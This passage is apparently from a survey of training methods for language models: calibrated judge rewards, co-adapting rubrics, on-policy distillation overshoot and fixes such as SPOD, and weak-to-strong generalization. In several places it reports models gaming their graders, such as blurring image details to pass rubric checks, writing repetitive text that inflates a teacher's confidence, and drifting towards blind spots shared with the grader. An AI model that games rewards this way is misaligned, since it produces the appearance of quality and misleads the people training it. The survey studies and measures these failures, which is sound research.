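Some graders don't need updating. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge with about 27 billion parameters that reads a mathematics problem and a response, but not the reference answer, and gives the probability that the response's final answer is correct. They calibrated the judge by fitting two numbers to 1,024 labelled responses from four other models, then froze it and used its probability as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B.

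They checked all 25,600 training responses against the true answers. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key and 72.8% for random rewards. Responses became longer, but by the same amount as when training on the answer key, so the added length was not a way of exploiting the judge.

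This was a mild test of ageing because the run was short and the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy with a second judge, which had the same base model and calibration procedure but took its probability from ordinary next-token predictions. That judge was less accurate, with rewards 0.09 to 0.13 too low, but it didn't drift much either. The steady gap may therefore reflect how little the policy changed more than the quality of the judge. The experiment also used a single random seed, and the first judge is a product of the researchers' own company.

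The judge did worse in a separate run on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. On average, it gave the answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The calibration data, in which 36% of the responses were correct, may explain both errors, because an uncertain judge leans towards the success rate on which it was calibrated. It would then underrate a policy that does better than 36% and overrate one that does worse. If so, even a calibrated grader's accuracy depends somewhat on the learner's ability, and the gap between estimated and actual success rates could widen in a run that improved the policy much more.

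Accurate scores also don't prevent saturation. In 57% of the groups in the main run, all eight responses were right or all eight were wrong, and the judge's scores gave the policy almost nothing useful to learn from. Judging is also easier for questions with definite answers than for medical advice or essays, where the criteria are open to dispute.

### When the grader and the policy adapt together

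Updating a grader carries its own risk. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that policies and graders which adapt to each other often end up "converging on shared blind spots". Suppose the rubric writer slightly favours long answers. The policy learns to write longer ones, and the rubric writer, rewarded for separating responses, learns to write rubrics that require still more detail. The scores continue to differ, so checking only for saturation would not reveal the problem. A trainer needs evidence beyond the scores to know whether the better response gets the higher one.

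Relaxing a criterion carries a different risk. A medical rubric might require responses to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. If none do, a relaxed version might accept any mention of seeing a doctor. The policy would then get credit for potentially dangerous advice, even though the new criterion looks like a milder form of the original.

As safeguards, CoCA tells the rewriting model to preserve each criterion's purpose and returns to the original rubric on every visit. The results suggest this mostly worked. On HealthBench's hard questions, the share of original criteria that all eight responses met was 15 to 21 points higher after training than before. With three judge models not used in training, CoCA still beat fixed rubrics by 2.7 to 4.0 points on average across the medical tests. Training could still have weakened a few important criteria without this showing in the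 averages.

Arbitrary tie-breaking didn't ruin RACE's rubrics, although it may have limited the gains. The best evidence is that the policy improved on benchmarks with checkable answers, where pleasing the grader doesn't help. The rubrics also outscored EvoLM's on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a grader prefers the better answer, by 49.2 to 46.0 with the small judge used in training and by 65.7 to 63.4 with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

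DynamicRubric's known rankings are a more direct safeguard, but they improved accuracy only slightly. Across six preference tests, the rubrics averaged 58.1% accuracy with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranking reward and 52.7% without the separation reward. The separation reward probably helps partly by producing fewer ties. The tests seem to count a tie as wrong, since the untrained rubric writer scored only 36% on JudgeBench, where random guessing between two answers would score 50%. The comparison measured only the rubrics' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained on them would drift towards shortcuts over a long run without the known rankings.

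A fixed grader doesn't prevent shortcuts either. In the virtual try-on experiments, the policy trained on rubrics learned to blur garment details, probably because a smooth image has fewer visible pattern errors for a yes/no check to detect.

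## Distillation from a teacher that the student surpasses

Distillation gives the model in training, called the student, a target at every token, whereas a reward model or a rubric gives one score to a whole response. Each target is the set of probabilities that another model, the teacher, assigns to the possible next tokens. In the traditional form, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, so it never practises recovering from its own mistakes.

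On-policy distillation, which Agarwal and colleagues brought to language models in 2024, has the student write the response or act in the environment. At each step, a frozen teacher computes probabilities for the next token or action, given everything the student has done so far. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the student's distribution and the teacher's. This helps where the teacher makes better decisions, but does harm wherever the student has surpassed it.

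### A rise past the teacher, then a fall

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, found that a student can pass its teacher during training and then lose much of its lead, which they call distillation overshoot. In one test, on a text-based simulation of household tasks called ALFWorld, a small Gemma model succeeded on 16.5% of the tasks before training, and its 31-billion-parameter teacher on 68.9%. The student reached 82.8% partway through training but ended at 73.7%. This rise and fall occurred in 9 of 11 runs with several versions of on-policy distillation.

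The table gives success rates for ordinary on-policy distillation. WebShop simulates online shopping, and ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments.

| Student and test | Student before | Teacher | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 11.6% | 80.0% | 86.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen, WebShop | 7.9% | 34.1% | 44.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 6.1% | 42.4% | 44.4% | 41.3% |
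| Gemma, ALFWorld | 16.5% | 68.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% |
| Gemma, WebShop | 27.3% | 38.0% | 44.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 22.6% | 61.1% | 53.9% | 53.9% |

The effect isn't universal. Gemma never passed its teacher on ScienceWorld, and Qwen's score there fell by only about six of 180 tasks. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score also exaggerates the peaks a little, though hardly enough to explain a fall of nine points.

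### How imitation wears away a correct choice

As with an ordinary label, the gradient on an action's logit is p − q, where p is the student's probability for that action and q is now the teacher's. Whenever the student gives an action a higher probability than the teacher does, training makes that action less likely, even if it led to success.

In one ALFWorld task, the student had to heat an apple and put it on a side table. Early in training, its probability of going to the microwave was only about 0.0001, but once there, it assigned a probability of 0.82 to the correct command, "heat apple". The teacher assigned that command only 0.076. By the 15th update, the student's probability of going to the microwave had risen to 0.87, and its probability of "heat apple" had dropped to 0.58. The student now completed the task because the gain at the first step far outweighed the loss at the second.

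The same imbalance appeared across tasks. Zhong and colleagues added up the changes in Qwen's success on each task between successive checkpoints. From update 5 to the peak at update 15, gains totaled the equivalent of 189 tasks and losses 7. After the peak, gains totaled 86 and losses 101. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model doesn't solve exactly the same tasks every time.

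The students declined mostly where their teachers were weak. At their peaks, both students solved 57% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, but by the end Qwen solved 31% of them and Gemma 39%. Near Qwen's peak, successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured had an average probability of 0.36, which fell to 0.12 within five updates. Over the same period, the average probability of actions that the teacher supported rose from 0.80 to 0.89.

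Zhong and colleagues also examined 25 tasks that Qwen solved at its peak but not at the end of training. From the successful attempt at each task, they picked the action whose probability had fallen most. The teacher disfavoured 92% of these actions, and 22 of the 25 lost at least half of their probability within five updates. The falls are large partly because they chose the actions that fell most. The comparison with tasks Qwen could still solve is more convincing, since the median fall was 41-fold in the lost tasks and 7-fold in the others.

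### A model with two decisions

Zhong and colleagues show how overshoot can arise in a task that requires two correct decisions. The student makes them correctly with probabilities p₁ and p₂, so it succeeds with probability p₁p₂. The teacher's probabilities are q₁ and q₂. Distillation changes each of the student's probabilities at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = λᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(qᵢ − pᵢ).

The last factor is the pull towards the teacher, and λᵢ measures how readily training changes that decision. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) appears because a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when its logit changes.

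In the example, the teacher makes each of two decisions correctly 83% of the time, so it gets both right and succeeds 68.9% of the time. The student starts with 99% accuracy on the first decision and 10% on the second, for a success rate of 9.9%. With λ₁ = 0.025 and λ₂ = 1, its accuracy on the second decision rises almost to 83% while its accuracy on the first is still near 99%, and success peaks at 82.0%. Accuracy on the first decision then slowly falls to 83%, and success settles at the teacher's 68.9%. The distillation loss decreases throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the decline.

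A student that starts below the teacher overall, but ahead on the first decision and behind on the second, is certain to overshoot if

λ₂q₂(1 − q₂) > λ₁q₁(1 − q₁).

Each side of the condition is the rate at which the student's gap to the teacher closes once the gap is small, so the condition holds when the student's weakness disappears faster than its strength. The condition isn't necessary for overshoot. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal in the example, the two sides are equal, yet success still peaks at about 74% because a probability of 0.99 falls slowly at first. A student that starts no better than the teacher on either decision can't overshoot in this model.

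In the model, every probability moves towards the teacher's and never past it, but a real student can overtake its teacher during training. Zhong and colleagues examined successful actions that a trained Gemma student favoured more than its teacher did, and found that their median probability before training was only 0.002. The student probably overtakes its teacher because a network's decisions share parameters, so training on one decision changes others. The 40-fold difference between λ₁ and λ₂ in the model is also illustrative rather than measured.

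### Withholding the target where the student succeeds

Zhong and colleagues propose Success-Preserving On-Policy Distillation (SPOD) as a remedy. SPOD protects an action if the episode succeeded and the teacher gives the action a lower probability than the student does. For protected actions, it removes the distillation loss and adds a penalty whenever the student's probability is below 0.5. All other actions keep the teacher's target. SPOD repeats the comparison at every update with fresh episodes, so its decisions to withhold a target stay current.

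A single decision shows why the method needs both the loss removal and the floor. Suppose the right action has probability p under the student and a lower probability q under the teacher. Removing the loss when the student chooses the right action only slows the decline in p, because the teacher's target still lowers p when the student chooses the wrong one. The average gradient shrinks from p − q to (1 − p)(p − q). With the floor alone, the average gradient below 0.5 is p² − q, so p settles at √q, which is 0.4 if q is 0.16. With both parts, p moves to 0.5.

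The ALFWorld results agree with this analysis:

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation, end of training | 80.7% | 73.7% |
| Ordinary distillation, best checkpoint | 86.1% | 82.8% |
| Floor only | 84.5% | 72.6% |
| Withholding only | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| SPOD | 91.0% | 88.9% |

Across the three tests, SPOD ended 7.6 to 15.2 points above ordinary distillation. It also ended above the teacher every time, though by only 0.6 points for Gemma on ScienceWorld.

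Stopping early can't replace SPOD, because skills peak at different times, and any single stopping point comes after some have begun to decline or before others have peaked. Gemma's success on tasks that involve examining an object peaked at update 15, then fell from 74% to 28%. Its success on cleaning tasks peaked at update 25, and on heating and cooling tasks at update 30, where it held. A practical rule, which stops training at the first drop in training success, averaged 54.8% for Qwen and 58.5% for Gemma over the three tests, compared with 65.7% and 66.2% for SPOD.

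SPOD needs an independent signal of whether each episode succeeded, which the teacher's probabilities can't supply. Ordinary distillation doesn't use this signal, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But other methods that use it did worse than SPOD. GRPO averaged 60.3% with Qwen, and ordinary distillation with extra training on successful actions scored 84.4% on ALFWorld. The signal also covers only the whole episode, so SPOD will protect some useless or harmful actions from episodes that succeeded anyway.

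*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) describes a check that takes less compute and is made once, before training. It samples eight responses to each problem from both the teacher and the student, then prioritizes problems on which the teacher does better. This identifies the student's initial strengths but misses any it gains later.

### Retiring the teacher

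A trainer with a success signal can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning and later drop the teacher. In *RetireOPD*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a teacher of the same size as the student, but only the teacher's prompt included written advice about the task. Their method removes the teacher once the gap between the two models' probabilities stops shrinking and the student's success rate reaches 90% of the teacher's.

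With Qwen2.5-3B on ALFWorld, the teacher was removed at step 60. The student finished at 93.8%, compared with 82.8% when the teacher stayed, 75.0% for GRPO alone and 79.7% for the teacher itself. Across models and tasks, the gap stopped shrinking anywhere between steps 50 and 90, which is a reason not to fix the removal step in advance, though the exact step seems to matter little. Six runs with other criteria removed the teacher between steps 50 and 100 and finished between 89.0% and 91.4%, with no clear trend. Zhong and colleagues found a similar stopping criterion inferior to SPOD, but they ended training when the criterion was met instead of continuing with reinforcement learning, so it isn't known which full method is better.

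In *RELAY*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared removing a teacher with refreshing it. Their teacher is a frozen copy of the initial model that can read the grading rubric, which the student never sees. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions for 200 steps, then continued from the same checkpoint in four ways. By steps 360 to 390, the validation score had risen by 5.06 points without the teacher, 4.11 with a weaker pull towards it, 3.76 with a teacher rebuilt from the current student, and 2.88 with the original teacher at full strength. Each figure comes from a single run.

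In this case the student scored about 40, while the teacher, which had the rubric in its prompt, scored 90.5. But a student that can't see the rubric can imitate only part of what the teacher does. Once it has learned that part, further imitation may bring little benefit, even if the teacher is still much better. Keeping this teacher until the student caught up would have meant keeping it too long.

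### Guidance that weakens late in long responses

On-policy distillation also requires the teacher to continue from text it would not have written. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, cut off a small student model's solutions to competition mathematics problems at various lengths and had a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The more text the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer, an effect the researchers call supervision fidelity decay.

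The decay was worse after distillation. According to the fitted curves, the teacher succeeds about 70% of the time with no student text, both before and after the student's training. After 14,000 tokens of student text, it succeeds about 48% of the time before the training and 31% after. The midpoint of the decline moved from 7,430 tokens to 7,040, and the level at which the curve flattens out fell from 0.41 to 0.23. The teacher was the same throughout, so the change must come from the student's text. But the comparison covers only two points in training, and problem difficulty may also play a part. If training helps the student finish easy problems sooner, the responses that still run to 14,000 tokens will come from harder problems.

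Liu and colleagues use reverse KL divergence, which in effect rewards each token by the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the teacher is unsure and spreads its probability evenly, its log-probability is the same for every token, so it no longer corrects the student towards the right one. Liu and colleagues argue that training then reinforces the student's existing preferences. Taken literally, though, the formula implies that training would flatten them, since the target is now an even distribution.

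Their remedy is to look one token ahead. Where the student is uncertain, the method compares eight candidate tokens and rewards those that would leave the teacher most confident about the token that follows. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average on six mathematics and coding tests from 45.8% to 48.4%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter student, the method lowered scores on three competition tests when training responses were limited to 3,000 tokens, but raised them by 2.9 to 4.9 points when the limit was 39,000. The teacher's confidence is an imperfect substitute for correctness, however. When Liu and colleagues gave the new reward ten times its usual weight, the student wrote repetitive text that made the teacher confident but didn't solve the problem. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar failure without such a reward, in which students drifted into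 long, repetitive responses that the teacher scored highly but rarely wrote itself.

A simpler approach is to train only on the beginning of each response. In *Less is More*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.3% to 51.8%, close to the student's own 51.0%, when it had to continue from 300 tokens of student text. With LoRA adapters, distilling only the first 100 tokens brought the student to 65.9%, compared with 62.4% for whole responses. When they updated all the parameters, whole responses did better (58.2% against 56.2%).

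It is unclear how much a teacher's guidance helps late in a response. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026) found that the teacher still disagrees with the student at that stage but is less able to distinguish good tokens from bad ones than it was earlier. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), however, the benefit of the teacher's corrections was spread fairly evenly over the response. The teacher in that study corrected the student while it was writing, which may have kept the later text familiar enough to the teacher for its corrections to keep helping.

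### Matching the teacher to the student

A teacher can also be too advanced for its student, a problem known as the capacity gap. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, distilled each of two Qwen teachers into a student with half a billion parameters, using solutions the teachers had written. The larger teacher solved 94.9% of GSM8K problems and the smaller one 88.5%, but their students scored almost the same, at 44.6% and 44.9% respectively.

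The method sorts the training problems from easy to hard, then uses the smaller teacher for the easy half and the larger one for the hard half. When the problems were ranked by the initial student's loss, the student's accuracy rose to 48.2%. Reversing the order of the teachers gave 45.1%, and reversing the order of the problems gave 45.5%. On StrategyQA, a test of commonsense reasoning, the method reached 55.5%, compared with 51.8% for the better single teacher.

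Cao and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the student's growing ability to learn from a stronger teacher. But both reversals also paired the larger teacher with easy problems and the smaller one with hard problems. The ablation has no run that starts with the larger teacher on hard problems and then moves to the smaller one on easy problems, so the gain could come entirely from matching teachers to problems, regardless of the student's stage. The schedule is also fixed before training, so it relies on a forecast of the student's progress. For choosing a single teacher, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends first checking that distillation improves the student at all, then preferring the better-performing teacher if the candidates differ substantially.

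Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Supervision to the Student's Learning Capacity*, adjust the amount of help during training instead of changing the teacher. Their teacher is the initial model with part of a worked solution in its prompt. For each token, they define difficulty as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability for its preferred choice and the student's probability for the same choice, or zero if the student's is higher. If the teacher gives its choice 0.8 and the student gives it 0.05, the difficulty is 2.8. If the student gives it 0.5, the difficulty is 0.5.

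The method keeps the weighted average difficulty near a budget of 0.3. It shows the teacher more of the solution when the average is below the budget and less when it is above. When the average is above the budget, the method also reduces the weight of the hardest tokens in the loss. Averaged over three model sizes and three mathematics competitions, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 58.7%. For the smallest model, accuracy rose from 41.5% to 42.4% when the method varied only the amount of solution shown, to 43.3% when it varied only the token weights, and to 44.0% when it varied both.

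The help changes with the student, but the budget stays the same throughout training, and the method doesn't measure how much difficulty the student can absorb. The smallest model's results depend heavily on the budget. Yang and colleagues tried five values other than 0.3, which gave between 40.8% and 42.0%, about the same as ordinary self-distillation. A trainer would have to find the right budget by trial and error, and some of the gain at 0.3 may be luck.

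## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Most of the teachers in the previous section start out stronger than their students. But when people provide the labels for training an AI system more capable than they are, the teacher is weaker from the start. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model in place of the human. They found that a strong model trained only on a weak model's labels usually outperforms the weak model, and called this weak-to-strong generalisation. Their models are now old, but later researchers have kept the experimental design.

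### Three models and one ratio

The design compares three models on the same task:

- The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on half of a dataset with the true labels. It then labels the other half.
- The strong student is a larger pretrained model, fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
- The strong ceiling is the same larger model, fine-tuned on the true labels.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

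PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches its ceiling has a PGR of 1. In an image-classification experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a network from 2012 that classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. A newer network reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7%, its ceiling, when trained on true labels, so its PGR was 4.1/7.1, or 58%. A still stronger network reached 64.2% on AlexNet's labels, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was lower, at 42%, even though its accuracy was higher.

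The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | Gap recovered | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About half, for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | Recovery rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% at small gaps | Recovery falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, rarely above 20% | Recovery stays low |

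PGR compares the student with its supervisor, not with the student's own ability before fine-tuning, so it can hide cases where fine-tuning made the student worse. On chess, some large students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning.

### From learning the task to copying the mistakes

A weak model's wrong label, like any noisy label, is wrong from the start. But whether the label is a better guide than the student's own answer changes with the student's ability.

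Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of yes/no questions correctly and its errors are independent of the student's. When the two disagree, exactly one is right. If the student is right 60% of the time overall, the supervisor is right in 61% of the disagreements (0.28/0.46). If the student is right 90% of the time, the supervisor is right in only 21% of them (0.07/0.34). Following the supervisor's label helps the student until its accuracy reaches 70% and hurts it after that, but ordinary training pushes the student towards the label throughout.

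Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first, then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student was learning which kinds of mistake the supervisor makes. It can't have been memorising individual labels, because it hadn't yet seen any example twice. When the student was only slightly larger, accuracy usually kept rising.

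On the language tasks, stopping training when the student scored best against the true labels gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. On reward modelling, the gain was about 5 points. These figures are slightly too high because the stopping point was chosen by test score. The method is also impractical, since a trainer who had the true labels wouldn't need the weak ones. A trainer can instead stop when the student agrees most with weak labels held out of training, but on the language tasks this gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping by the true labels.

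Agreement with the supervisor is a poor guide to the student's accuracy, because agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student gives the same answer on 95% of the questions the supervisor gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The student is then right 78.5% of the time and agrees with the supervisor 84.5% of the time. If further training raises the 95% to 97% and the 60% to 80%, agreement rises to 91.9% but accuracy falls to 73.9%.

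Contrary to the simplest version of this account, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they have more capacity to fit them. Small models' errors may be hard for a larger model to reproduce from limited data.

### How long to train, and on how many labels

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive the rise and fall for a simple network in which only the output weights change. The student's error has two parts. The bias, which is mostly the part of the task the student hasn't yet learned, falls during training, while the variance, which comes from the randomness of the particular teacher, rises. On a scale where a student that has learned nothing has an error of 1, the student's error converges to the teacher's if training continues indefinitely.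 Stopping earlier can reduce the error to the square of the teacher's at best, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error no lower than 0.01. The student may not reach this limit on a task with several components, because the components can need different stopping times. Early stopping had the same problem in distillation, where a student's skills peaked at different times.

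Limiting the number of labels can take the place of early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression with p coefficients, where teacher and student have the same capacity and the student trains to completion on m of the teacher's labels. If m is at least p, the labels determine every coefficient and the student copies the teacher exactly. If m is smaller, the student learns the smallest coefficients that fit the labels, which keeps only part of the teacher's solution and favours the directions in which the inputs vary most.

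In this way the student loses both some useful signal and some of the teacher's error. It beats the teacher if it loses more error than signal. With too few labels it loses too much signal, and with too many it keeps too much error. The width of the range that works depends on the data. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no number of labels lets the student beat the teacher. If the variation falls off gradually from one direction to the next, a number of labels equal to any fixed fraction of p can work in a large problem.

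*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows a similar pattern in a small neural network trained on weakly labelled datasets of three sizes. With 75 examples, the student fitted every label and was about as accurate as its supervisor on new data. With 2,000, it overtook the supervisor. With 20,000, it generalised well early on, then got worse with further training. For language models, Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 distillation study in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. Their own thresholds apply only to the linear models they analyse.

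### The confidence loss

If the student's answers become better guides than the labels, the trainer can gradually move the target from one to the other. Burns and colleagues do this with what they call an auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes/no question, let w be the weak supervisor's probability of "yes" and f the student's. The student's prediction is hardened into h, which is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is the cross-entropy between f and the mixed target

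(1 − α)w + αh.

The weight α rises linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, then stays there. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The trainer resets the threshold for every batch so that exactly half of the examples are above it.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. At the start of training, the target is 0.3 and the gradient on the student's logit is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which pushes the student strongly towards the supervisor's view. At α = 0.5, the target is 0.65 and the gradient is 0.15. At α = 0.75, the target is 0.825 and the gradient is −0.025, so training slightly strengthens the student's disagreement.

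The method recomputes the student's part of the target at every step, but the schedule for α is set in advance. That schedule is a forecast that, after a fifth of training, the student's predictions will be reliable enough to receive half or three-quarters of the weight.

The median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The 25% is lower than the "about half" in the table, which Burns and colleagues give as typical for a GPT-2-level supervisor, so the size of the gain depends on which starting figure is used. The student agreed with its supervisor less often, mainly because it copied fewer mistakes. At large gaps, the advantage of using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training shrank from 15 points of PGR to about 5. Smaller students did slightly worse than with plain weak labels, as the disagreement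 calculation predicts, because a student that is hardly better than its supervisor shouldn't get half of the weight.

Part of the target comes from the student's own predictions, so it reinforces what the student already believes. The threshold prevents one form of collapse, in which the student answers "yes" to everything, much as the speech models came to output only blanks. But it requires knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", and it is practical only for tasks with few possible answers. It also can't correct a confident mistake. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong on examples in the weak model's blind spots, where a target based on confidence would reinforce the error.

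Results on other tasks have been less impressive. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on kinds of preference data they hadn't trained on. Training on weak labels instead of true ones lowered accuracy by 1.15 points. A confidence-based method reduced the drop only to 1.05 points, while the paper's own method, ANCHOR, reduced it to 0.23.

### Estimating how far to trust each label

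A trainer can also discard labels that look wrong. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that this can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. Their two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and on mathematics it recovered up to 100% of the gap for some models.

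EM Posterior, a method that AI agents invented, estimates the weight for each label instead of setting it in advance as the confidence loss does. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents search for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on chat preferences with a half-billion-parameter supervisor. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, and EM Posterior scored 0.78.

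EM Posterior starts from the untrained student's preference between the two responses. It estimates how reliable each weak label is from features such as the supervisor's confidence, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the label with the student's preference. If the student gives response A a 90% chance of being better and a supervisor that is right 70% of the time chooses B, the new label gives A a probability of 0.27/0.34, or 79%. After the student is trained on these labels, the method uses its new predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, recomputes the labels and trains the student again. It does this twice.

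The agents could submit predictions for scoring any number of times, which probably inflated their results. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their best method also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the model's initial preferences, which were too weak to correct the labels. Labels recomputed from the student's own judgments can improve only if those judgments already contain the right answer in some form.

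### Smaller steps between supervisor and student

The trainer can also narrow the gap between supervisor and student by bootstrapping, in which the weakest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next. Chains of overseers, discussed in the next section, rely on the same idea. Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping on chess, with two intermediate sizes between the supervisor and the final student. Accuracy kept rising as the student grew, whereas it levelled off with a single step. Each round used 50,000 new puzzles, so the whole chain trained on more puzzles than a single step did, which may account for part of the gain.

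Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues suggest that this is because a wider gap between the models lowered the recovery only in chess. Bootstrapping replaces one wide gap with several smaller ones, so it can't fix low recovery that has another cause.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tries to get better training text from the weak model by comparing versions of it from before and after preference tuning and favouring the words that tuning made more likely. Suppose tuning raised one word's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and left another's at 0.5. Ordinary decoding favours the second word. The contrastive score averages the logarithm of a word's probability after tuning with the logarithm of the factor by which tuning changed it. This gives 0.24 for the first word and −0.35 for the second, so the method favours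 the first. The strong model first imitates the resulting text, then learns to prefer it to its own responses.

The table shows average scores on two tests of instruction following. The supervisors had 3 billion parameters.

| Training of the strong model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Text from the weak model before tuning | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Text from the weak model after tuning | 35.9 | 27.2 |
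| Weak-model text with the confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Contrastive | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Students trained to imitate the untuned weak model did much worse than untrained students, and the confidence loss didn't prevent this. But the tuned supervisor may not have been weak on these tests, since a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same kind of tuning scored 37.8, more than the untrained student.

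Smaller gaps between student and supervisor gave larger gains. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion parameters. But the experiment narrowed the gap by using a better supervisor, so the larger gain may come from better text rather than from the smaller gap.

### Weak critics

A supervisor that can't answer a question may still be able to make a useful comment on someone else's answer. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, use a weak model in this way. In each epoch, the method works as follows:

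1. The student writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak critic comments on each answer, and the student revises the answer in light of the comment.
3. The trainer keeps a comment if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct.
4. The student, without seeing the comment, learns to match the probabilities it assigns when the comment is in its prompt.

The critic never changes, but it keeps commenting on new answers from the student. If the student stops making one kind of mistake and starts making another, the next comments can address the new one, whereas a stored label would stay the same. However, the published algorithm also keeps the comments from earlier epochs, so late in a long run many of the comments concern answers by older versions of the student.

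On IFEval, a test of instruction following, a 14-billion-parameter student rose from 61.6% to 68.7% with a critic of about 4 billion parameters, though its score dipped to 64.8% along the way. On 121 graduate-level science questions, a smaller student rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six epochs but fell to 39.3% after ten.

Some of the benefit may come from the second attempt rather than the comment. Jin and colleagues also tested comments without any training. When the student had sixteen attempts at each IFEval prompt, it succeeded at least once on 77.8% of prompts without comments, 90.8% with comments, and 88.0% with comments chosen because they had spoiled a correct answer. The content of the comments mattered more on a set of hard science questions, where the student succeeded on 83.8% without comments, 90.4% with comments, and 83.3% with the spoiling comments. They did not test the student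 revising its answer without a comment.

The training method also needs known answers to decide which comments to keep. A person supervising a model on questions nobody can check wouldn't have this filter, so misleading comments would get through.

### A student that has already learned

In all of these experiments, most of the student's ability comes from pretraining, and supervision mainly draws it out. In the image experiment, which is the clearest case, Burns and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on the student's frozen features, yet the student recovered 42 to 58% of the gap. On several language tasks, showing the largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them on weak labels. On reward modelling, first training the student on the conversations without ratings raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points.

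Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how pretraining affects a student's ability to surpass its teacher, using hundreds of saved checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Students taken from early in pretraining failed to surpass their teachers, and the ability emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining continued. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a theoretical account in which the student brings hard, general skills from pretraining and the teacher adds an easier, specialised one. Too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard skills.

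The labels become less suitable because the student first learns to use what it knows and then begins to lose that knowledge, not because it acquires new abilities under supervision. A long reinforcement-learning run could be different, since the student might keep gaining ability while its supervisor stayed the same. Yao and colleagues varied the student's ability, but they trained each checkpoint separately, and bootstrapping also starts each round with a new pretrained model. Neither approach shows what happens when one student surpasses its supervisor during a single run.

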